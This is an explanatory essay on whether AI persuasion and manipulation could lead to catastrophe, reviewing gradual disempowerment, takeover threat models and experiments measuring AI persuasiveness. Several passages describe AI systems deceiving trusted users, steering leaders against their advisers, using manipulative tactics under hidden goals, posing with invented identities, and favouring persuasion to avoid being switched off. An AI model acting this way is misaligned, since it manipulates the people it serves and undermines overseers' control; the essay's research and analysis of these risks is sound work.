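The future could also be ruined without anyone seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people largely because they depend on people to keep them going. As AI takes over this work, that protection weakens, even if no AI seeks power.

The argument about culture is evolutionary. Some ideas, such as recipes and currency, spread because they help the people who adopt them, while others spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses or by coercion. Until now, both kinds have needed human minds to carry them. This has limited the harm they could do, because a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear along with their community. But if AI systems write, select and pass on most of what circulates, an idea could keep spreading while its human followers did badly,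 or after it had hardly any left.

Kulveit and colleagues give a real example, though they acknowledge that it did little harm. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile and occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations and journalists wrote about them, so Sydney became part of the text used to train later models. Models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1 405B, would then slip into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. People did much of the spreading because they found Sydney interesting, so the case shows that machines can help preserve a cultural pattern, but not that they can do it alone.

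AI could also speed up cultural change. It could test huge numbers of conspiracy theories or political messages and keep the ones that spread best, before people develop what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies". People have slowly become warier of spam and online radicalisation, for example, but they may have less time to adapt to future threats.

The loss could become permanent because culture, the economy and the state influence each other. Companies that profit from replacing people could spend some of the profits on making the replacement seem normal. The public would then be less likely to demand laws against it, and the companies would grow richer. Eventually, people might be unable to secure even basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues call this permanent loss of influence an existential catastrophe. But culture could not produce this outcome by itself. An ideology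 hostile to humans spreading among AI systems would do little harm unless those systems also controlled things that people needed.

In another gradual account, manipulation weakens society until it can't survive a shock. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this an accumulative risk, as opposed to the decisive risk of a sudden disaster such as an AI takeover. Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and each successful manipulation has left people more vulnerable to the next. Surveillance and mass unemployment have also damaged society. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash and people riot, and the distrust created by manipulation makes it much harder for people to cooperate to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation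 may never recover.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both of these accounts show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People interpret what is happening to them, organise against it, and sometimes reverse it. Attempts to influence them can also provoke reactance, the urge to resist pressure. The criticism is a little too harsh, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that pressure from the economy and the state would make this difficult. Kasirzadeh also allows for partial recoveries. Still, neither account shows that opposition would fail. Jedlička doesn't assume it would succeed, and expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause severe social conflict.

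### Whether the damage would last

These mechanisms differ in how directly they lead to an existential catastrophe. Kokotajlo describes worse judgement as an existential risk factor, which seems right. Manipulation is also a risk factor in Kasirzadeh's scenario, where the catastrophe is the collapse that follows. Barnes's isolated groups would be a risk factor if they merely failed to cooperate, but a catastrophe if all of humanity became stuck with bad values. A coup would be an existential catastrophe only if it produced a regime that controlled the world and could not fall. Gradual disempowerment is by definition a catastrophe if it is permanent, but manipulation is only one of its causes.

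History gives us reason to doubt that manipulated beliefs would be permanent. Nazi rule in Germany lasted 12 years. The Soviet Union lasted about 70, even though the state controlled the schools and the press for nearly all of that time. Europeans executed tens of thousands of people for witchcraft but eventually stopped. If propaganda could lock in a society's beliefs forever, one might expect some government to have done it by now.

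But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that war, rather than better arguments, defeated fascism. Such recoveries depended on conditions that AI could remove. A world government would have no foreign armies to fear. Human supporters lose faith or die, but a regime could keep replacing its AI workforce from a stored copy that was perfectly loyal. AI surveillance could find dissenters before they organised. False beliefs also tend to cause practical problems, which might matter less in a society where AI did the practical work. Recovery also takes time, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. If so, even a dictatorship as short as the Nazis' could last long enough to acquire technologies that would help it survive.

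Kasirzadeh instead replies that the modern world is so interconnected that a collapse could spread everywhere, as the effects of COVID-19 did. This explains how a disaster could become global but not why people could never rebuild, and most economies did recover from the pandemic.

The argument from AI-supported regimes is stronger, but surveillance and loyal machines would do most to keep such a regime in power. Persuasion would mainly help get people to accept them. Persuasion would matter more if people sincerely wanted their own values never to change. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a religious believer who uses future neuroscience or brain implants to make their faith almost unshakeable, and then does the same to their children. Such a family would not have to be policed to stay faithful. But the technology does not exist, and the danger would be existential only if nearly everyone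 used something like it or lived under people who did.

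## The case that manipulation falls short of an existential threat

Some sceptics doubt that AI can become much more persuasive than people. Others accept that it can, or that it already has, but don't expect this to end in catastrophe. These positions need different answers, because a chatbot that out-argued every champion debater would be a serious problem for the first but would hardly trouble someone who thinks that winning arguments rarely brings power.

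### A low ceiling

Sceptics who deny that an AI could be superhumanly persuasive suspect that persuasion has a fairly low skill ceiling. A genius can't beat a careful child at tic-tac-toe, because correct play always ends in a draw, whereas a small group of chess players reliably beats everyone else. If extraordinary political talent existed, the sceptics argue, some people would have risen to power again and again in very different circumstances. Famous politicians instead rose once or twice, which could just mean that they were in the right place at the right time. Hypnosis is a weak counterexample because it works mainly on people who want it to. Even in sales, where companies train people to persuade, success beyond a modest level of skill seems to depend mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts.

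In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom". A task can have little headroom because it is easy, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is chaotic, like forecasting the weather many weeks ahead. A crowd's reaction to a speech may be unpredictable in the same way. Grace guesses there is a lot of headroom in the areas that matter for AI risk, but says this isn't obvious.

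Bocconi University describes research suggesting that language models may be close to the limit of how persuasive a single political message can be. But AI has changed people's minds considerably more in conversation than with single messages, so that limit may not apply to conversations.

The historical evidence is weaker than it looks, because we would see few repeated successes even if skill mattered a great deal. A chess player can play thousands of games, but a politician gets only a few chances at power, and the winners usually try to keep it instead of starting again elsewhere. Some politicians do seem to have had unusual talent, such as Lyndon Johnson, at least in Robert Caro's biography. And if salespeople succeed mainly by finding the right customers and making many attempts, an AI could do both on an enormous scale without being more eloquent.

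Some sceptics add that evolution has already optimised humans for persuasion, since our ancestors depended on winning allies. But those ancestors each had one lifetime and a limited number of acquaintances, so evolution could not select for the ability to learn from a million conversations at once. The limits of human persuasion are therefore weak evidence about what a system with that ability could do.

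AI may already be better than people at winning trust, which is one part of persuasion. Patients have rated AI's medical diagnoses well above those of the average doctor, and some users of companion chatbots become deeply attached to them. This trust may rest partly on a misunderstanding. A person who writes 600 words in answer to a question has clearly taken some trouble over it, and people may assume the same of an AI, which can write that much with almost no effort. The effect may fade as people get used to this. It is also unclear how far such trust would let an AI change what people want.

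### How people check what they are told

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are hard to manipulate and that almost all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether they come from preachers, politicians or advertisers. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he gave an evolutionary explanation. If listening usually harmed the listener, animals would evolve to stop listening. Chimpanzees, for example, mostly ignore a person who points to show them where something is. Humans can safely learn far more from each other because they check what they hear, which Mercier calls "open vigilance".

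People first check whether a claim is plausible by comparing it with what they already believe, and by default they reject it if the two clash. A speaker can overcome this with an argument the listener can follow, or by being someone the listener trusts. Trust depends on whether the speaker seems to know the truth and has a reason to tell it. You might trust your brother about most things, but not when he is playing against you at poker and advises you to fold. Advertisements and propaganda usually come from strangers with an obvious interest and leave no time for a long argument, so they mostly appeal to people who already agreed.

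Mercier says that tired and distracted people tend to stop changing their minds. If people believed things by default and needed effort to reject them, exhaustion would instead make them easier to persuade. During the Korean War, captors starved and beat prisoners and made them read Mao for hours, but won almost no sincere converts.

Mercier also argues that many strange beliefs have little effect on behaviour. An employee who sees the boss shredding documents will probably be frightened and keep quiet. People who say that the CIA organised the September 11 attacks often say so loudly, as if the CIA would never come after them. This is a problem for any plan that depends on human proxies, who would have to act on what the AI tells them, perhaps at great risk to themselves.

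Mercier told 80,000 Hours that he isn't worried about AI making public debate worse, though he added that he doesn't know much about language models. He agreed with the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that AI's persuasiveness would probably level off not far above that of the most charismatic people.

But Mercier's theory also describes how an AI could succeed. A good assistant gives arguments that its user can follow, and it builds up a record of being right. If it is misaligned, its user can't see its interests as easily as they could see a poker player's. Mercier thinks that a philosopher like Peter Singer would persuade many more readers if he could answer each one's objections in person. He also mentions an experiment in which canvassers visited people at home and talked with them about transgender rights for 20 minutes. The conversations had a small but detectable effect on people's attitudes.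 He doubts that anyone could do this on a large scale, partly because people don't have the time. Chatbots can now hold such conversations in place of canvassers, but people still have to find time for them.

The theory also covers only part of human psychology. Wiblin asked about gambling machines, whose designers seem to have found a bug in the human brain. Mercier agreed that these machines manipulate people, but said they exploit mechanisms his book doesn't cover, since nobody has to talk a gambler into going to the casino. Vigilance against false claims would do little to protect people from an AI they found hard to stop using. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* argues more broadly that Mercier underestimates how well self-interested manipulation and deception can work.

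### Getting people to listen

A persuasive AI can only influence people who pay attention to it. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, accepts that AI is persuasive. He writes that five years ago he would have doubted that chatbots could beat experienced campaigners at getting people to part with money, but he now calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects such bottlenecks to limit both the good and the harm that persuasive AI can do for the foreseeable future.

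Getting people's attention can matter more than being persuasive. Suppose a campaign contacts 100,000 people, 1 percent of them hear the argument out, and 10 percent of those change their minds. The campaign wins over 100 people. An AI that was twice as persuasive would win over 200. But if half of the people contacted had listened, even the original argument would have won over 5,000.

Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Although an AI can do the talking very cheaply, the total cost falls by only a quarter to a half.

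People may also behave differently when nobody pays them to listen. The AI in the UK government's experiments was most persuasive in long conversations full of information. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it is unclear to what extent people would choose to have such conversations outside an experiment.

An AI that flooded the internet with misinformation wouldn't necessarily get people to read more of it. Simon and Altay argue in *Generative AI and elections* that people who read misinformation mostly seek it out because it fits what they already think, and the internet already offers them plenty. Making it more polished might not help much either. A blurry phone video shared by the BBC will have far more influence than a polished one shared by an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it.

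These arguments are convincing about adverts, fake news and unwanted messages, but less so about assistants, because users start the conversation. More than a billion people a week already use ChatGPT this way. When people ask chatbots about elections, employers and marriages, the AI already has their attention on those subjects. That attention doesn't automatically carry over to other subjects, and someone who asked for a soup recipe would notice a lecture about tax policy. But if the effect of one conversation fades, an assistant that people consult every day can renew it.

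The bottleneck also matters less if the AI needs only a few people. A minister who relies on an AI adviser gives it attention every working day. So even if Simon is right that AI won't swing elections in the near future, it might still be able to capture a government from the inside.

### Adaptation

A hacker who finds a flaw in a program can use it on every computer that runs the program until someone fixes it. People are harder to attack this way because they share their experiences. Simon and Altay point out that lying has always been easy, and that people have coped by warning each other about liars, punishing them and rewarding honest sources. They expect these safeguards to survive AI. Mercier similarly notes that people have been able to fake photographs convincingly for decades, but readers still believe a picture in a newspaper they trust, because the newspaper's reputation would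 suffer if the picture were fake.

People could adapt to persuasive chatbots too. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon expects people to find reasons to discount what chatbots tell them, just as they discount politicians and news media they dislike. He is more worried that governments, parties and the media could further weaken trust in these institutions by using AI carelessly. That would seriously damage democracy, but it falls well short of human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

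An AI seeking power would also have competitors. Grace imagines a future in which little changes, because better adverts soon meet better "immune responses" and brilliant AI prosecutors face brilliant AI defence lawyers. She adds that power depends on many things besides intelligence, including money, allies, social standing and a reputation for being trustworthy. An AI might start with few of these, and people could refuse to grant it more.

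The main weakness of this argument is that people can adapt only to what they notice. Thousands of people can see a dishonest poster, and a rival can denounce it. But the public doesn't see a chatbot's advice to one minister, and if that advice is nearly always good, the minister has little reason to check for the exceptions.

People also keep falling for some well-known tricks. Wiblin's example is multilevel marketing schemes, in which recruits hope to profit by recruiting others and nearly all of them lose money. These schemes have attracted people for decades, even though a quick online search would reveal the problem. Mercier suggests that many recruits may lose only a little and enjoy the selling, but admits that he doesn't know the data. Still, each new generation has to learn about scams for itself, while a programmer can fix a flaw on millions of computers with one update.

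Competition between AI systems might not protect people either. Grace notes that in a zero-sum contest, AI could beat humans even if nobody gained overall. If AI lawyers argued both sides of every case, the verdicts might be much the same as before, but human lawyers would lose most of their influence over them. Similarly, rival AI systems might keep each other from taking over while people gradually lost influence.

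Adaptation could also go too far, as with MacAskill and Moorhouse's minister who ignores every argument. Wiblin expects that if nobody could tell which sources were reliable, the result would be "mass indifference and mass stubbornness" rather than mass persuasion. Mercier agrees, but thinks this is unlikely as long as people want the truth and governments allow someone to supply it. If it did happen, manipulation would become less of a threat in itself and more of an existential risk factor, because people would ignore true warnings too.

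### Whether manipulation adds any danger

Even a very persuasive AI might not make the world more dangerous than it would otherwise be. One reader of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* asked what catastrophic thing such an AI could talk people into that biased technical advisers couldn't. The reader also expected developers to control what AI systems say about the most important questions, such as whether AI is misaligned. The author agreed that developers would try but wasn't confident they would succeed, especially if AI turned out to be very hard to align.

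The reader did describe one much worse situation, in which events become too complicated for leaders to understand, even with the help of advisers who argue against each other. If the simple default options would also lead to disaster, the leaders would have to defer to an AI they couldn't check. The reader thought the problem would then be how to build advisers that deserve this trust.

The author answered that an AI adviser would have greater reach and would control what officials read. The author thought many small decisions might add up to a catastrophe, and didn't rule out that a few very important ones could make it much harder for AI to go well. The author's example was an AI that gets a leader to fire or distrust particular advisers.

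The author and the reader were partly discussing different systems, since the reader usually thinks about somewhat weaker ones than the author had in mind. The reader accepted that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to the stronger kind, so the two nearly agree about the danger itself. People who defer to a competent adviser aren't necessarily being foolish, but if the adviser then deceives them, it is manipulating them, even if it earned their trust honestly.

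Another version of the argument is that an AI capable of taking over through manipulation would have faster routes to power. Suppose, for illustration, that a very advanced AI that tried to take over would succeed 60 percent of the time by hacking and inventing weapons. If superhuman persuasion raised this to 63 percent, it would add only 3 percentage points, even if the AI used persuasion in every successful attempt. If a weaker AI would succeed 2 percent of the time without persuasion and 12 percent with it, persuasion would add 10 points, although this AI would be less dangerous overall.

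A sceptic could argue that an AI too weak to seize power directly may also be too weak to keep a minister's trust for years without slipping up, and that an AI able to keep that trust may not need the minister's help. Manipulation would then make a large difference only for systems that can keep the minister's trust but can't seize power directly.

This in-between stage could still matter if AI becomes superhuman at persuasion well before it becomes superhuman at other things, as Altman expected in 2023. Even a much stronger AI might prefer persuasion to attack as long as people could switch it off, because they would have more reason to leave it running if it gave them good advice than if it attacked them.

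## Whether AI can persuade far better than people can

In short typed conversations, AI now changes people's minds more than human experts do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven earlier studies, most of which tested single messages, with 17,422 participants in total, and found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders. Larger experiments with newer models have since found a clear lead for AI, so persuasion can exceed what skilled humans achieve, at least in text chat. How worrying this is depends on why AI is ahead and how much further its lead could grow.

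### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison with skilled humans. It reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, typed back and forth with a partner who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. Half of the conversations lasted longer than 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

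The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and were told to argue from facts and evidence. In the first two experiments, they moved people an average of 13.9 points further than the control conversation did, which was more than any group of humans managed.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | Ordinary people recruited online | 8.2 |
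| Tournament winners | Laypeople who got through a four-round persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Competitors from world debating championships | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters after training against the AI | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

These leads come from slightly different comparisons. For example, counting only the AI conversations in the same experiment raises the lead over the uncoached debaters to 6.0 points.

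The human experts had good reason to try hard, since they could prepare their issues in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses, and the canvassers also earned £140 an hour. Yet none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. The best, a coached debater, moved people 9.9 points. Of the participants who began by opposing the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a human. So AI was much better at converting opponents, but it still failed to convert about half of them.

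As part of their coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far they had shifted each past partner's views. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in an old conversation. The debaters improved with this coaching but still lost to the AI.

Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI models wait about as long as a debater and write messages of about the same length, these models and the coached debaters finally tied. The difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of under two points either way.

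Slowing the AI to human speed also reduced the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation, from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims very closely predicted how persuasive a group was. After the researchers accounted for that number, they could detect no further advantage from being an AI. They also couldn't explain the AI's lead by a more confident tone, because it used fewer emphatic words than the humans did.

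The chat software probably exaggerated the AI's lead somewhat. To stop people from pasting in chatbot text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting. They also kept human persuaders from typing while waiting for a reply. A real campaigner could paste in prepared answers, which would not help with unexpected questions but might close much of the speed gap.

### Donations and petitions

Participants give up nothing by changing their answer on a 100-point scale, so the fourth experiment tested whether they would give away money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers an extra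 6.6 pence.

These figures are from the November version of the paper. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter about AI research, described the June version, which put the AI's lead at 10.8 pence instead of 14.7 and called the AI "nearly 3x" as effective as the canvassers. The November version says more than three times. The June title also claimed that AI systems out-persuade expert humans, whereas the November title limits the claim to text.

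The ratio is less certain than the AI's lead, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, and the ratio changes enormously across that range. The sums are also tiny. Linch thinks the paper substantially overstates this result, because people may decide quite differently about larger amounts of their own money. Giving away 20 pence of an unexpected pound doesn't show that an AI could talk someone out of their savings. Canvassers are also used to talking with people aloud, so they can't use some of their skills in a chat window.

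Signing a petition is another small but real action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities had AI models try to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, a conversation of about seven minutes made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

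The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The second experiment tested eight AI strategies. Providing information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at producing signatures, increasing signing by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan exactly when and how they would act increased it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies did best, at 23.7. Across conditions, the effect on opinions did not predict the effect on signing. But with only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

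Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An AI seeking human proxies might therefore not have to convert anyone. It could look for people who already sympathise with some cause and prompt them to act. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk, unlike helping with a coup.

The petition results also complicate the explanation of why AI beats experts. The AI beat the canvassers at fundraising too, but if facts change opinions and do little to make people act, an advantage in delivering facts wouldn't necessarily help it raise money. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would concretely achieve, and participants rated it higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive mechanisms they were asked about, with the largest difference in helping them form a plan to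 give. Nobody has tested a slowed-down AI at fundraising, so speed may not be the whole explanation there.

### What makes one model more persuasive than another

An earlier and even larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), tested how a model's persuasiveness changes when developers make it bigger, train it to persuade, or tell it to argue differently. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models and reported their opinions before and after on a similar 100-point scale.

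Persuasiveness rose slowly with model size. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, adding 10 points would take roughly two million times as much computing power. Among the most advanced commercial models, the researchers found no reliable effect of size, perhaps because each company trains its models differently after the initial stage. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

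Training a model specifically to persuade can matter more than making it bigger. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model that predicted how much each possible reply would change the participant's mind. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small, freely available model, from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as one of the GPT-4o versions. Training models to imitate successful conversations did not help. The selection method added only about 0.6 points on average to commercial models, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

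The result for the small model is more worrying for safety. A large company can refuse to let its best model run a manipulation campaign, but it can't stop somebody from improving a free model that runs on their own computer. AISI seems to take this seriously, since it withholds most of the conversations from the later experiments with experts from the public, partly because people could use them to train persuasive models.

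The instructions a model received mattered too. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's moral values. All of this had a larger effect than personalisation.

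Unfortunately, the models' claims became less accurate as they made more of them. Independent checks rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive choices would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they initially disagreed, and that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

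The evidence suggests that the AI did not win people over by lying. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model trying to produce many facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material, in which case the falsehoods would be a side effect of quantity. This is only mildly reassuring, because false claims can do damage if they persuade people about as well as true ones, as they did in the later experiments with experts.

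### Manipulative tactics

All these experiments measured persuasion by any means, fair or unfair. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tried to study manipulation more directly, testing the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, some divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and some chose between two invented health supplements.

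In each case the model had a hidden goal, such as steering the person towards the risky fund. For some participants, it was also instructed to use specific manipulative tactics. For others, it was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A third group read cards that favoured one option instead of talking to the model.

The researchers measured efficacy and propensity. Efficacy was how often people changed their beliefs or took an action the model promoted, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus, compared with people who had read the cards. Propensity was how often the model used manipulative tactics. Another AI model checked the conversations about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, invented urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of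 replies when the first model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it wasn't.

In the policy conversations, both versions of the model generally beat the cards, with no significant difference between them, even though one used these tactics over three times as often as the other. In the other two domains, the more manipulative version had an advantage on some measures, such as getting people to switch supplements. The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where participants found it repetitive and the cards were unusually convincing.

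Part of the explanation is that people were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or made the person doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and a model might start using guilt because a person is already resisting. But an obvious guilt trip could also easily backfire.

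Another part of the explanation is that efficacy counts everyone who changed their mind, even if a fair argument convinced them. If ordinary arguments persuaded most of these people in both versions, a few extra threats and guilt trips would barely change the total. The experiment suggests that crude manipulation adds little to what a capable model can achieve without it in a short conversation, but it does not show that manipulation is harmless.

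Subtler manipulation might add more, but the eight tactics would not include it. For example, the prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run uses none of them. A developer who checked only for these tactics could approve a model that steers people very effectively, and might reject one that makes threats nobody takes seriously.

### Tests on AI models instead of people

Success rates are far higher in some tests because the target is another AI model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested whether ten recent models could change an AI voter's opinion. The models succeeded in 82 to 99 percent of attempts. In a second test, they manipulated how AI models voted 65 to 94 percent of the time.

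We can learn very little about humans from these numbers. The first test counted any movement in the right direction as a success, however small. According to the report, models also give way too easily because developers train them to satisfy whoever they are talking to. Liu and colleagues reduced this weakness by training models to hold their position, which cut the average change of opinion in one small model by 62 percent. The results still matter because, if people let AI assistants read, negotiate and buy things for them, a persuasive AI might sway the assistant more easily than its owner.

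### Whether speed can override judgement

If AI wins mainly by supplying more information faster, these experiments give little support to the fear that a machine could persuade people by exploiting a hidden weakness in the human mind. The AI did what a well-prepared advocate does, but without having to stop and look things up. At human speed, it was about as good as a coached champion debater, whereas a method that exploited such a weakness would presumably still have worked in 55-word messages.

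An advantage in quantity is also easier to counter than a secret exploit. If a second AI argued the other side just as quickly, the person would have twice as much to read, but neither side would have an advantage in quantity. That protection depends on the person hearing the second AI, which the politician with one trusted assistant would not.

AI is still the better persuader, even if it only ties with people when it has to work at their pace. Nobody who wanted to persuade people would slow their AI down, except perhaps to make it seem human. Even the slowed-down version is concerning, because anyone with access to such a model can have thousands of persuaders, each as good in text as a coached champion.

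Whether so much information leaves people's judgement intact depends on why it persuades them. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possibilities that their data can't separate. Each claim might add a little weight to the case. A longer list might also be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. In both cases, the person is weighing reasons, and would be right to change their mind if the reasons were true. But people might also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. That would make a bad position just as persuasive, since a good enough researcher can find 37 claims in favour of almost anything.

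Even people who weigh claims sensibly need to know which ones are true, and the participants mostly couldn't tell. Whether they felt that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no relationship to the share of that partner's claims that were false, and they felt just as well informed by false claims as by true ones. This makes people's judgement much less useful as a protection, though I would not call it overriding their judgement.

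### How much further the effects could grow

Writing faster probably can't by itself make AI much more persuasive, because people's reading speed is limited. In the experiments with experts, the AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, that takes about eight minutes to read, more than half of a 14-minute conversation. The benefit of extra claims also shrinks. Going from about 12 claims to 37 added roughly 4 points, and if the same pattern continued, another 4 points would take more than 100 claims. To be much more persuasive, an AI would have to choose its arguments better or get more of people's time.

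Voice and video might make an AI more persuasive, since people may respond more strongly to a warm voice or a sympathetic face. But speech could also remove the AI's main advantage, which is speed. Nobody can follow a voice that talks five times as fast as a person, so an AI and a human would deliver information at much more similar rates. The AI would still have more facts at hand, while the human might gain from being physically present. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open which side would benefit, and note that recent studies of political messages found only a small advantage for video over text.

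Long relationships are a more plausible way to raise the limit on how persuasive AI can be. The participants talked with strangers, but people might place much more trust in a chatbot they have used for years. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes long-running trials in which people sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. Such attachment would give an AI more chances to persuade people, but it doesn't show that they would believe what it told them. People also have long relationships with each other, so an AI that is more persuasive than a stranger may not be more persuasive than someone's doctor or best friend.

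Repeated conversations could also make up for how quickly the effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

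If an AI added 12 points in a conversation every month and 40 percent of the accumulated effect survived until the next one, the total would climb towards 20 points and level off there, because each month's losses would equal its gains. The 40 percent is roughly what the *Science* study found for GPT-4o after one month. Real effects seem to fade more slowly after that, which would make the total higher. But people might tire of hearing the same case. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid humans at persuading people to choose both right and wrong quiz answers, but its influence declined over repeated interactions while the humans' did not. No experiment has yet followed an AI that tries to change someone's mind over months.

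Direct training could also raise the limit on how persuasive AI can be. The method in the *Science* study only chose among replies a model had already drafted, and judged them by their effect on opinions within one conversation. A company or government could instead train a model on what people did weeks later. Nobody has published such an experiment, and the modest gains for commercial models are a reason not to assume it would work extremely well.

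Linch adds that experiments may underestimate existing models because ethical researchers don't let them behave as badly as a real manipulator would. OpenAI's contractors rated GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones from a Reddit debating forum. When researchers from Zurich secretly used the model on the forum itself, it reached about the 98th percentile at changing users' minds. Its accounts used invented personal histories, including that of a trauma counsellor. The two percentiles measure different things, because a contractor can rate an argument highly without being persuaded by it. But a false identity may help an AI persuade people even if false statistics don't, because it changes how much they trust everything else the AI writes.

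Hackenburg and colleagues, however, point to theories of communication that posit hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded. The measurements so far are compatible with such limits but don't establish them. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points in 2025, and the mixture of models in the later experiments moved them 13.9. The comparison is rough because the issues and participants differed, but it looks more like steady improvement than explosive growth. The scale also ends at 100, so it can't register much change in people who already agree, and it doesn't measure whether an AI has made someone willing to take risks for a cause.

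### Altman's forecast

On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman predicted that AI would achieve superhuman persuasion before superhuman general intelligence. He added that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes" (University of Birmingham, *Super-persuasive AI*). Three years later, whether he was right depends mostly on what counts as superhuman persuasion.

AI has already beaten experts at persuading strangers in typed conversations, so the forecast looks right if that counts as superhuman persuasion. If the term means the top tier of Linch's scale, the experiments cover too little to show that AI has reached it. In October 2026, Linch estimated that AI was somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion overall, largely because its effects outside experiments seemed so small. Rapid progress towards automated AI research has since made the order of events less certain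 as well.

Altman has since said that accidental persuasion by AI worries him more than an intentional takeover, according to the summary of his October 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. The experiments provide little evidence about accidental persuasion either, because in nearly all of them someone had told the AI what to make people believe.

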